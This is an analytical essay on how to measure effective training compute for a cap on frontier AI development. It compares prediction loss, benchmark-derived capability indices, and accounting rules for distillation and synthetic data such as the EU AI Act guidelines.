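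The same problem may affect OpenAI's own graph. thezvi reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Suppose the newer tokens were 5% longer on this code. A newer model's loss of 0.91 would then equal 0.867 on GPT-4's scale, and the graph would show no progress where there had been some. With a = 0.05 and a floor of zero, the missing progress would be a factor of about 2.7 in effective compute, and more if the floor is higher.

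So far, the only direct comparison with another developer comes from Microsoft. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base model has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A base model is one that has finished pre-training but not post-training. The two numbers are comparable because Microsoft uses the same tokenizer. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), which calls the model MAI-Base-2, reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters and was pre-trained for 38 days on 16,000 Nvidia chips.

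Suleyman called Microsoft's access to the test set a special case, because OpenAI gave permission and Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI with a licence to its technology. A rival such as Google would have to get the private code from OpenAI or give OpenAI its own model. He suggested that developers might have to report bits per byte on other test sets. Microsoft AI had already reported its base models' bits per byte on held-out code, question answering, science and mathematics in *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1*.

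Bits per byte removes the effect of the tokenizer, but developers would still have to agree on which text to measure loss on. Magic's figures show how much this choice matters. For each kind of text, Magic divided the FLOP another developer had used by the FLOP its own recipe would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Test text | Magic's efficiency relative to DeepSeek V4 Pro | Relative to Nemotron 3 Ultra |
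|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers | 21x | 22x |
| Physics papers | 29x | 24x |
| Private code | 48x | 47x |
| Computer science papers | 120x | 69x |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127x | 15x |

The multiplier against DeepSeek V4 Pro varies sixfold depending on the text, although the two recipes stay the same. The ranking of the other two developers also changes, as DeepSeek's model has a slightly lower loss than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on mathematics papers but a clearly higher loss on worked solutions. Microsoft also gave a range, claiming that its new model has 4 to 12 times the pre-training efficiency of DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2*.

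Some of this variation reflects real differences between models. Magic wants to automate coding and AI research, and chose its training data accordingly. A cap that measured loss only on code would therefore be stricter for a company like Magic than for one whose models mainly answer questions about law or history. Similarly, Pachocki left GPT-2 and GPT-3 off his graph because their training data made loss on code a poor guide to their general ability. Measuring loss on several kinds of text, with fixed weights, would reduce the problem, but the choice of weights would determine which developers reach the limit first.

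The best reply to this difficulty is that comparing losses within one company is already useful. thezvi argues that, at first, how one developer's losses change over time matters more than how they compare with another's. That is true for monitoring progress, but a common limit also requires losses to be comparable between developers, because a developer will not stop at a loss of 0.70 if it suspects that a competitor's model with the same loss is stronger.

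Even OpenAI's own series may be unreliable. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and points out that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. With little test text, a few files that resemble one model's training data could shift the average.

### Whether a lower loss means a more capable model

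How well a model predicts OpenAI's internal code doesn't directly measure how useful the model is. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to any useful task, but argues that it matters because new abilities have appeared as perplexity fell. He also says that it was not clear in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, said more bluntly that nobody on Earth had predicted this.

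The record from GPT-3.5 onwards fits Pachocki's account but does not prove it. As thezvi observes, almost everything about these models has improved over time, so any measure of progress would correlate with mathematical ability. OpenAI's mathematics results also came from models with extensive post-training, so the jump at 0.76 could have come partly from better reasoning training in the same upgrade.

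In its account of the proposal, PYMNTS reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy. It is probably referring to *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026), a January paper that predates Pachocki's post by ten months and so is not a reply to it. The paper examines how perplexity combines how often a model is right with how confident it is.

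Their formula for yes-or-no questions shows how accuracy and log-perplexity can conflict. A model that is right 80% of the time and always gives its answer a probability of 80% has a log-perplexity of 0.50. A second model that is right 85% of the time but always 99% confident has a log-perplexity of 0.70. The second model is more accurate but scores worse, because confident mistakes raise log-perplexity sharply.

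The researchers also proved a result about how most versions of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, copy strings of ones and zeros. If such a model confidently copies a long enough string, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with almost the same log-perplexity. Changing one digit in a very long string barely changes the model's output, so the model repeats the original digit. This mistake has little effect on log-perplexity because it is averaged with thousands of correct digits.

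They also trained a small transformer to determine whether a string contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the lengths used in training, up to 16 digits, accuracy rose as log-perplexity fell, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 digits, the correlation became positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities.

The harmful error for a cap is underestimating what a model can do from its loss, which could happen when an overconfident model is tested on unfamiliar material. Testing a large model on ordinary code is closer to the case of the short strings, where loss worked well. The experiment used one small model and an artificial task, so it is weak evidence about how often the problem would arise at the frontier. Still, it is a good reason to choose test text that resembles the training data of every developer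 under the cap, which is hard if they train on different mixtures.

In Magic's data, prediction loss and competition scores rank two large models in opposite orders. On worked solutions to mathematics problems, Nemotron 3 Ultra has a loss of 0.619 bits per byte and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 0.678, so Nemotron predicts them better. On a private set of 400 competition problems, however, Magic lists Nemotron 3 at 27% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 65%. Magic suspects that Nvidia's post-training was weaker. Alternatively, the loss may be misleading here, because a third model, Kimi K3, wrote the worked solutions, and a low loss may partly reflect how well a model predicts Kimi K3's style.

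Magic's results agree much better with Pachocki when the comparison is between models trained with the same recipe. Two of Magic's own models had losses of 0.647 and 0.587 on the same solutions. After a short period of reinforcement learning, the first solved 31% of the competition problems and the second solved 72%. When a developer keeps its methods fixed, a lower loss seems to make later training much more effective.

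There are exceptions even then. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied versions of an openly available model with about one billion parameters. After fine-tuning, the version pre-trained on 3 trillion tokens did over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than the version pre-trained on 2.3 trillion. They called this "catastrophic overtraining" and traced it to the parameters becoming more sensitive over very long pre-training, so that the same amount of later adjustment does more damage to what the model has learned.

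Both versions had been trained on more than 2,000 tokens per parameter, about a hundred times the ratio often recommended for a fixed amount of compute. Some current models have similar ratios. By Magic's count, DeepSeek V4 Flash was trained on about 2,400 tokens for each parameter active at a given moment, though the figure would be lower if all its parameters were counted. Overtraining would make a loss cap too strict for some models, since the developer would use up its allowance on improvements that disappear after fine-tuning. A cap that is too strict is less dangerous than one that is too loose, and a developer can avoid the problem by stopping pre-training earlier.

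The strongest argument for using loss is that loss on a fixed text has remained informative from GPT-2 to GPT-4, while benchmarks have not. Pachocki points out that the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era were largely saturated by GPT-4, and that modern benchmarks would reveal little about GPT-2. The difficulty of predicting abilities from loss also supports a limit, in a way. If nobody can say what a model with a loss of 0.69 will be able to do, developers have a reason to study models at 0.76 thoroughly before they train one at 0.69.

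### What loss misses after pre-training

Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly improves what a model can do but, as Pachocki acknowledges, does not lower its perplexity. Prediction loss can therefore miss large gains in capability. In thezvi's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have far apart benchmark results. GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5.2, at its longest reasoning setting, at 152.0, with a confidence interval of about 149 to 157. (Another edition of the index lists it at 153.8.) Even the bottom of that interval is about 23 points above GPT-4's score.

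If developers had agreed in 2023 never to go much below GPT-4's loss, OpenAI could still have built GPT-5.2. A loss-based calculation would give the two models nearly the same effective compute. The comparison is approximate, because the change of tokenizer may hide some progress in pre-training and thezvi read the values off a graph. But one would expect the acceleration that Epoch AI links to reasoning models to include gains that loss does not measure.

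Pachocki could reply that pre-training determines how much post-training can improve a model, so a cap on loss would indirectly limit post-training too. On his account, GPT-4 was the first model that could use step-by-step reasoning productively, and this motivated OpenAI to develop reasoning models. That may be true, but the history of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 suggests that the gains from post-training can still be very large, and nobody has shown how large they can get.

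A loss cap would be better timed now than in 2024, because it would restrain pre-training when pre-training is driving progress. thezvi sees pre-training improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, with a huge drop in loss between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 and a further drop to the next internal model. However, developers under the cap would have a strong incentive to move their effort back to post-training and longer reasoning, so the proposal would depend heavily on Pachocki's "other measurements", which he did not specify.

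### The unknown floor

Pachocki's remaining difficulty is that nobody knows E, the term in the scaling law for the inherent unpredictability of the test text. As a model's loss approaches E, each further reduction is harder to achieve and represents a larger gain in ability.

The people who choose a series of limits need some idea of the floor, because equal steps in loss do not correspond to equal steps in effective compute. An inspector can check whether a model has crossed a limit without knowing the floor. The table compares two invented curves for OpenAI's test set. One has a floor of 0 and a = 0.05. The other has a floor of 0.5 and a larger value of a, chosen so that both curves have the same slope at a loss of 0.76.

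| Step in loss | Increase in effective compute, floor at 0 | Increase in effective compute, floor at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.76 to 0.69 | about 7x | about 9x |
| 0.69 to 0.62 | about 8x | about 23x |
| 0.62 to 0.55 | about 11x | about 400x |

For the step into Pachocki's window, the two curves nearly match. Two steps later, they differ by a factor of more than 30. Developers could therefore agree on a first limit near today's losses without settling the question of the floor, if they know the current slope. They should not fix the whole series in advance, because each new generation of models would reveal more of the curve, which they could use to set the next limit.

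### Responses from researchers and developers

Ajeya Cotra of METR welcomed the disclosure and called perplexity "a natural metric to track and create limits around" in many possible schemes for pacing AI development. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because a very large part of the acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

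Thomas Larsen, who had criticised effective FLOP two years earlier, also supported a cap in *Preliminary analysis of capping pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, though he called it "potentially incomplete, potentially gameable". He would favour it much more strongly if it came with measures against unused algorithmic progress, meaning efficiency gains that a developer has found but not yet applied to a full training run. Pachocki's version meets part of Larsen's earlier criticism because it specifies a quantity and a test set and needs no conversion into FLOP. Larsen's complaint that loss doesn't measure gains from reasoning and tools still applies.

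Other developers have disclosed less. Hindustan Times reported that figures from other companies were not available, and only Microsoft's has appeared since. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to publish theirs, but Anthropic does not appear to have answered. According to thezvi, Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations, but it has not named a specific alternative measure.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, suspects that the unredacted version of METR's study contains equivalent losses for Anthropic's models, though he says he has no inside information. He argues that such numbers cannot be very commercially sensitive, since OpenAI chose to publish its own. But Pachocki acknowledges in his post that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, which gives some support to the opposite view.

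Anthropic may also have a legal reason for not publishing its prediction losses. It recently listed its shares, and thezvi writes that it is in a quiet period until 14 December, during which securities law discourages new disclosures. If it published the prediction losses now, investors could ask why the prospectus had left them out.

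## Measuring effective compute by benchmark scores

Benchmark scores reflect gains from reasoning and tool use that prediction loss misses. But they don't give an amount of compute on their own. They are percentages on tests of very different difficulty, and most models have scores for only some of the tests.

Researchers convert benchmark scores to effective compute in two steps. They combine the scores into a capability index, which gives each model a single number, and then estimate how much training compute a reference recipe would need to reach that number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out a method for both steps in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Epoch AI, where several of them work, uses the first step to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

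### Combining benchmarks into one index

The method resembles the statistics behind some standardised exams. Each model has an ability, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, and a logistic (S-shaped) curve predicts the score:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

- score(m, b) is the share of benchmark b that model m gets right, from 0 to 1.
- C_m is the ability of the model.
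- D_b is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.
- α_b is the slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. It is high when the questions are all about equally hard.
- σ is the logistic function, which keeps every prediction between 0 and 1.

For example, on a benchmark with a slope of 5, a model whose ability is 0.2 above the benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and one whose ability is 0.2 below it should score 27%.

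Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They fitted all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The method works despite the gaps because some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, and their scores show how much harder the new ones are. Researchers can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Ho and colleagues left out any model with fewer than four benchmark results because it would give too little overlap.

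The scale is arbitrary. For example, adding 1 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. The paper therefore sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5 has 150. The paper gives those models abilities of 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on its scale equals about 24 ECI points.

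Some evidence suggests that the index measures more than skill at the tests in it. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete. Ability, as measured by the index, accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. But both measures use well-defined tasks with checkable answers, so the match is only weak evidence that the index tracks performance on messier work.

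### Converting the index into compute

The second step assumes that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

C = k · ln(F) + b

Here F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the ability gained each time ln(F) rises by 1, and b represents the quality of the training recipe. Two recipes with the same k but different b give parallel lines, and the better recipe reaches any given ability with less compute.

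Researchers calculate a new model's effective compute as F = e^((C − b) / k), where C is the model's ability and k and b come from the reference recipe. F is the compute at which the reference line reaches that ability.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's open models. Within a family, the models share the same algorithms and data and differ mainly in size, so a difference in ability should come from compute. The table gives their results converted into ECI points. The last column shows how far off effective compute would be if a model's ECI were wrong by 5 points.

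| Reference family | k | ECI points per tenfold compute | Effect of a 5-point error |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 9.9 | 3.2x |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 11.0 | 2.9x |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 6.6 | 5.8x |
| Average | 0.168 | 9.2 | 3.5x |

As a convenient approximation, a tenfold increase in compute raises the index by 10 points. An error of 5 points then changes the estimate of effective compute by a factor of 10^(5/10), or about 3.2.

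This error grows with the distance between the new model and the reference models. In the September 2026 edition of the index, Epoch AI lists the largest LLaMA 3.1 model at 129.0 and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. A line through the three LLaMA 3.1 models rises by about 8.1 points per tenfold increase in compute, and Claude Fable 5 is about 32.5 points above the line's upper end. Extending the line would put its effective compute at about 10,000 times the training compute of the largest LLaMA 3.1 model. With the paper's slope of 6.6 points, the estimate would be nearly 90,000 times.

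Neither figure is usable for a cap. A regulator would need reference models much closer to the frontier, and there is little information for choosing them. In a comment under Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a team member noted that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones. A regulator could require developers to report their training compute confidentially, or pay for a new family of reference models.

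A regulator could also state the cap as a maximum index value, just as a loss-based cap can be stated as a minimum loss. An inspector could then check a model without knowing k or b. But the regulator would still need them to work out how many index points correspond to, say, a doubling of effective compute, and a developer would need them to plan a training run.

### The yearly gain in efficiency

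Ho and colleagues used the same equation to estimate how quickly training becomes more efficient. Among frontier models, excluding those trained on a stronger model's outputs, they found that b rose by 0.297 units a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year. Estimates across the three families ranged from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

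They tried several other approaches:

| Approach | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| Most efficient models instead of most capable | 9x | 3x to 40x |
| k estimated from all models together | 2.7x | 1.1x to 6.5x |
| Compute and release date in one regression | 20x | 7x to 40x |
| Direct comparison of models with similar ability | about 10x | 2x to 400x |

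The estimate of 2.7x is probably too low. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so a line fitted through all of them attributes some of the algorithmic gains to compute. For the same reason, the regression on compute and release date separates the two effects poorly. Direct comparison avoids fitting a slope, but each comparison used only 6 to 12 models.

Even so, the main estimate suggests that more than half of yearly progress would continue under a constant cap on raw compute, if algorithms kept adding to ability at the same rate. Frontier ability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.3.

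### Gains from reasoning and tools

On the index, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 at 150 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6, with a 90% interval of 134.9 to 139.4 for GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, a large model that does not reason at length before answering, in February 2025, and GPT-5, which does, in August.

OpenAI has not published the training compute of GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, but outside estimates suggest that GPT-5 used less. If so, a cap on raw training compute at GPT-4.5's level would have allowed GPT-5. The paper places GPT-5 0.56 units above GPT-4.5 on the index, which is about a year of frontier progress. With the average slope, GPT-5 has about 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5. The factor is 16 with the LLaMA 2 slope and over 100 with the LLaMA 3.1 slope, so the size of the gain is very uncertain. But GPT-5 is far above GPT-4.5 with all three slopes, and a cap at GPT-4.5's index value would have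 blocked it.

Ho and colleagues describe a similar case in a footnote. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well, but used around a fifth as much training compute.

Reasoning models have also sped up progress on the index. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, these rates correspond to effective compute growing about 25x and 4x a year, respectively.

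The faster trend may not apply to every kind of task. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI found the acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to use because a computer can check the answers. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect. If the difference is real, an index made up mostly of mathematics and code would show effective compute growing faster than one built from tasks like WeirdML's.

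### Saturated benchmarks and faulty questions

A benchmark is most informative when models get about half of it right. Near 0% or 100%, the logistic curve is almost flat, so a small change in score corresponds to a large change in ability. The table shows what a two-point rise in score would mean on a single benchmark with a slope of 5, using the paper's average k.

| Rise in score | Rise in ability | Increase in effective compute |
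|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 0.016 | 1.1x |
| 90% to 92% | 0.049 | 1.3x |
| 97% to 99% | 0.224 | 3.8x |

Benchmarks reach this flat region quickly. Epoch AI puts the usual time to saturation at one to three years. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, the general-knowledge test that Larsen had suggested as a trigger. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93%, a range narrow enough that the differences could be noise.

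About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so a model that answers every question correctly can't score much above 93%. A regulator who doesn't know about the errors will assume that a model at that ceiling can still improve. The formula has the same flaw, because its curve goes up to 100%. Researchers can correct for this by lowering the top of the curve once someone has found the bad questions.

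When nearly every model scores close to zero on a very hard benchmark, researchers can't tell how difficult it is, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. A regulator that relied on such an estimate could assign too high an index value to the first model that does well on the benchmark.

The index is therefore least certain at the frontier, where a cap would apply. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points, the top of that interval implies more than four times as much effective compute as the bottom.

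METR's time horizon also depends on having tasks that the best models fail, and it becomes imprecise when there are too few of them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. Harder tasks would help, but METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour to establish how long each task takes a person, so one 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

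### The software around the model

Most modern benchmarks use a harness, software that gives the model the questions, manages its memory and runs its tools. Ho and colleagues point out that scores often depend heavily on this setup.

Suppose a model scores 62.7% on a benchmark with a standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a harness that uses its own developer's features for managing context (the text a model can see at once). If this were the only benchmark and its slope were 5, the two scores would differ by about 1.3 units of ability, or a factor of about 2,000 in effective compute. Combining many benchmarks would reduce the effect, but the error wouldn't average out if one developer had better harnesses than its competitors across many tests.

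Most of the scores behind the index come from outside sources, which Ho and colleagues say generally don't test every model with the same harness. When a model has several scores from different setups, they use the highest. That is sensible for a cap too, since the concern is what the model can do with good software. But it means a model's effective training compute can rise after training has finished, if someone writes a better harness. Using a standard harness avoids this and makes comparisons fairer, but it underestimates some models.

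### Choosing the benchmarks

Developers specialise, so a single number does not fully capture a model's capability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than the index predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which asks a model to work out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models show the opposite pattern. Adding coding tests would therefore make the cap stricter for Anthropic, and adding image tests would make it stricter for Google. The number of tests also matters, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight even though the questions are the same.

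The overall trend is less sensitive to these choices than any one model's score. When the researchers repeatedly dropped random sets of benchmarks, the median estimate of yearly progress barely changed, and 95% of the estimates were between 0.43 and 0.64 units.

They also looked for signs that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that major developers report than on those they don't, which is equivalent to about twice the effective compute. A gap that size could easily be due to chance. Under a cap, developers would instead have a reason to make their models score badly, which is harder to detect from published results.

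Anthropic's version of the index shows how much the choice can matter. The company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview calls this version an "internal fork of ECI". According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an unofficial summary of the system card, the fork covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch AI's public data, so the fork's values are not directly comparable with those of the public index.

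On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview was well above the company's earlier trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the trend changes at Claude Opus 4.5. METR later used this version when it found faster progress at Anthropic. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd noted that outside estimates on Epoch AI's scale put Mythos Preview at around 161, roughly on trend. His best guess was that Anthropic's version contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the high end of Epoch AI's.

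However, the outside estimate was converted from Anthropic's scores, so the mix of benchmarks can't be the whole explanation. The choice of comparison probably matters too, because Anthropic compared Mythos Preview with its own earlier models, while the outside estimate compared it with the best models from any developer. Todd points out that Anthropic had been behind on the index and may simply have caught up. *How good is Mythos?*, which looked at other benchmarks, places the model a month or two ahead of the trend on average, and about three months ahead on one coding test where memorised answers may have helped.

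Todd also reports hearing that Anthropic had set its scale incorrectly, by assigning 130 to the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original from June. The October version scores 134.3 in Epoch AI's September 2026 edition. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, its scale would be stretched by about 27%. That wouldn't affect the ratio between two growth rates, but converting Anthropic's points into compute with Epoch AI's slope would give the wrong answer.

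Models built for one purpose are a more serious problem for a cap. Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model can have a low index value and still be very capable in its field. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 may contain an example, an internal model that the company did not intend to release. The model was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, about a month of progress, but *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) describes a big jump on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers. thezvi guesses that Anthropic deliberately left out many general skills because the model didn't need them. A general index would have shown little change, even though the model may be unusually good at speeding up AI research.

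### Fixed and renewed test suites

A regulator could use the same benchmarks every year. This keeps the scale stable and makes the rule easy to understand, but the benchmarks saturate. Once most frontier models score near the maximum, the regulator can't tell a model just under the cap from one far above it.

The alternative is to keep adding harder benchmarks. Ho and colleagues used 38, and Epoch AI had 41 in the index by June 2026. Keeping new benchmarks on the same scale requires linking items, which are tests or models that connect the old suite to the new one. Suppose a model has an ability of 2.0 on the old suite and scores 27% on a new benchmark with a slope of 5. Under the formula, the benchmark's difficulty is 2.2, and a newer model that scores 73% on it has an ability of 2.4.

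An error in the link affects every model that depends on it. If a better harness raised the older model's score from 27% to 35%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty would fall to about 2.12. The newer model's estimated ability would then fall to about 2.32 and its estimated effective compute by more than a third, although the model itself had not changed. A regulator could reduce this risk by testing many linking models on both suites with the same software.

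Small errors can also accumulate. If each yearly renewal made new models look 0.05 units less able than they are, estimates of effective compute would be too low by a factor of 1.35 after one year and 2.4 after three. Under a fixed cap, developers could then train models well above the intended limit without anyone noticing.

Psychologists who design exams have studied this problem for decades. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, discusses the Rasch model, a simpler version of the formula in which every question has the same slope. The Rasch model allows "test-free measurement", which means that a comparison between two test-takers doesn't depend on which questions they answered. Epoch AI's index doesn't guarantee this, because benchmarks have very different slopes.

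Epoch AI fits all the data in its index together, so adding a benchmark or model can change the values of old models that nobody has retested. GPT-5.2 had an index of 153.3 in the September 2026 edition, and other editions have listed it at 152.0 and 153.8. That 1.8-point spread is equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 in effective compute. Such revisions are harmless in research, where a later estimate is usually a better one, but under a cap they could put a developer in breach a few months after it trained a compliant model.

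A regulator could avoid this by judging each model by the edition in force when its training began. It would also have to keep the old linking models and their harnesses working so it could rerun them whenever it added a benchmark.

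## Counting data, distillation, post-training and inference

A raw FLOP count measures the compute a developer used on a model. Prediction loss and benchmark scores show how well the model does on one body of text or one set of tests. A technique can improve these results a lot while adding little to the FLOP count.

### Data

A raw compute count gives every token the same weight. If a developer replaces a page of repeated adverts with a page from a physics textbook, the model learns more but the FLOP count stays the same. Better data selection does lower the loss, as long as the test text resembles the text the developer chose to keep.

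Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated what careful selection was worth in one case. The developers of a large language model had trained it further on a carefully cleaned set of scientific text, using about 10% of the original training compute. To get the same improvement by training longer on ordinary data, they would have needed about 5x the compute on science and engineering benchmarks and more than 67x on mathematics benchmarks. A raw count would have risen by only 1.1x. (Some of the gain presumably came from the subject of the text and not from the cleaning.)

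Developers can also train a better model on the same text by using more compute. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited compute. They expect text to run short because web text grows about 3% a year, while pre-training compute grows about fourfold. Developers usually respond to a shortage by repeating the text and enlarging the model. Both eventually raise the loss on new text, because the model starts to memorise its training text.

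The researchers raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and discourages memorising, to as much as 30 times its usual value. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. The standard recipe reached a loss of 3.75. With stronger weight decay, the fitted curve levelled off at 3.43 as the model grew, and adding ensembling lowered that limit to 3.17. The standard recipe would have needed 5.17 times as much text to reach 3.17.

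The 5.17x figure is the limit for infinitely many models of infinite size, so nobody can train the model behind it. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it was worth 3.75x as much text. With the paper's settings, training that ensemble takes roughly 10²⁰ FLOP, compared with about 10¹⁶ for a single pass over 200 million tokens with a model of the usual recommended size.

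A raw count includes all the compute the technique uses, so a raw cap would discourage it. Developers under such a cap would run short of compute before they ran short of text. The benefit shows up in both loss and benchmark results, and the best ensemble did 9% better on average than the best standard model on three simple benchmarks.

A saving in data can be mistaken for a saving in compute. In another test, an ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text beat a single model trained on 73 billion, which the paper reports as a 17.5x gain in data efficiency. But each of the eight models trained on the 4 billion tokens twice, which makes 64 billion tokens processed in total, so the ensemble may have saved hardly any FLOP. It is also uncertain how the method would perform at the frontier. The fitted curves suggest that the gain persists with more text, but the pre-training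 experiments used at most 1.6 billion tokens, and frontier models train on trillions.

### Distillation and synthetic data

Kim and colleagues then trained a single model with 300 million parameters on text written by an ensemble of eight models of that size. The ensemble had a loss of 3.32. The single model reached 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of the same size trained directly, so it kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement with an eighth of the parameters.

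Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, generate its output, and train the student. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters trains on 20 trillion tokens, then generates 10 trillion tokens, of which the developer discards half. A student with 50 billion parameters trains on the remaining 5 trillion and on 5 trillion tokens of ordinary text. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per parameter, a third of the compute needed to train on one.

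| What the rule counts | FLOP added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's output that the student reads | 5 × 10²⁴ | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| Teacher's output that the developer discards | 5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Teacher's training | 6 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 × 10²⁵ |

Depending on the rule, the same student has anywhere from 3 × 10²⁴ to 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a range of 24x.

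The European Union has the most detailed published rule among those discussed here. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. This presumption triggers duties such as evaluations and incident reports but does not limit training. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes compute used to generate synthetic data that isn't publicly accessible, so a developer that generates 100 such samples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100. In the example above, the developer would stop counting at the third row and report 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold.

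The Commission lets developers leave out several other uses of compute:

- training the teacher in distillation
- training reward models, which score another model's answers during reinforcement learning, and other auxiliary models
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it apart from other public text
- exploratory research that helps only through what people learn from it
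- evaluations and other diagnostic work

The exemption for public data is sensible for a duty to notify, but it would be a large loophole under a cap. If the developer in the example published the teacher's output before using it, its count would drop to 3 × 10²⁴. The exemption for research is also large, because most R&D compute spending goes to work other than final training runs (Epoch AI, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*).

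The guidelines also allow estimates to be off by 30%. A developer could report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model that took 1.17 × 10²⁵. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The United States had a narrower rule for a time. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*). A 2025 joint analysis by Epoch AI and writers from a Google DeepMind policy newsletter compared the two approaches. Under the US order, developers counted pre-training and post-training compute but not synthetic data generation.

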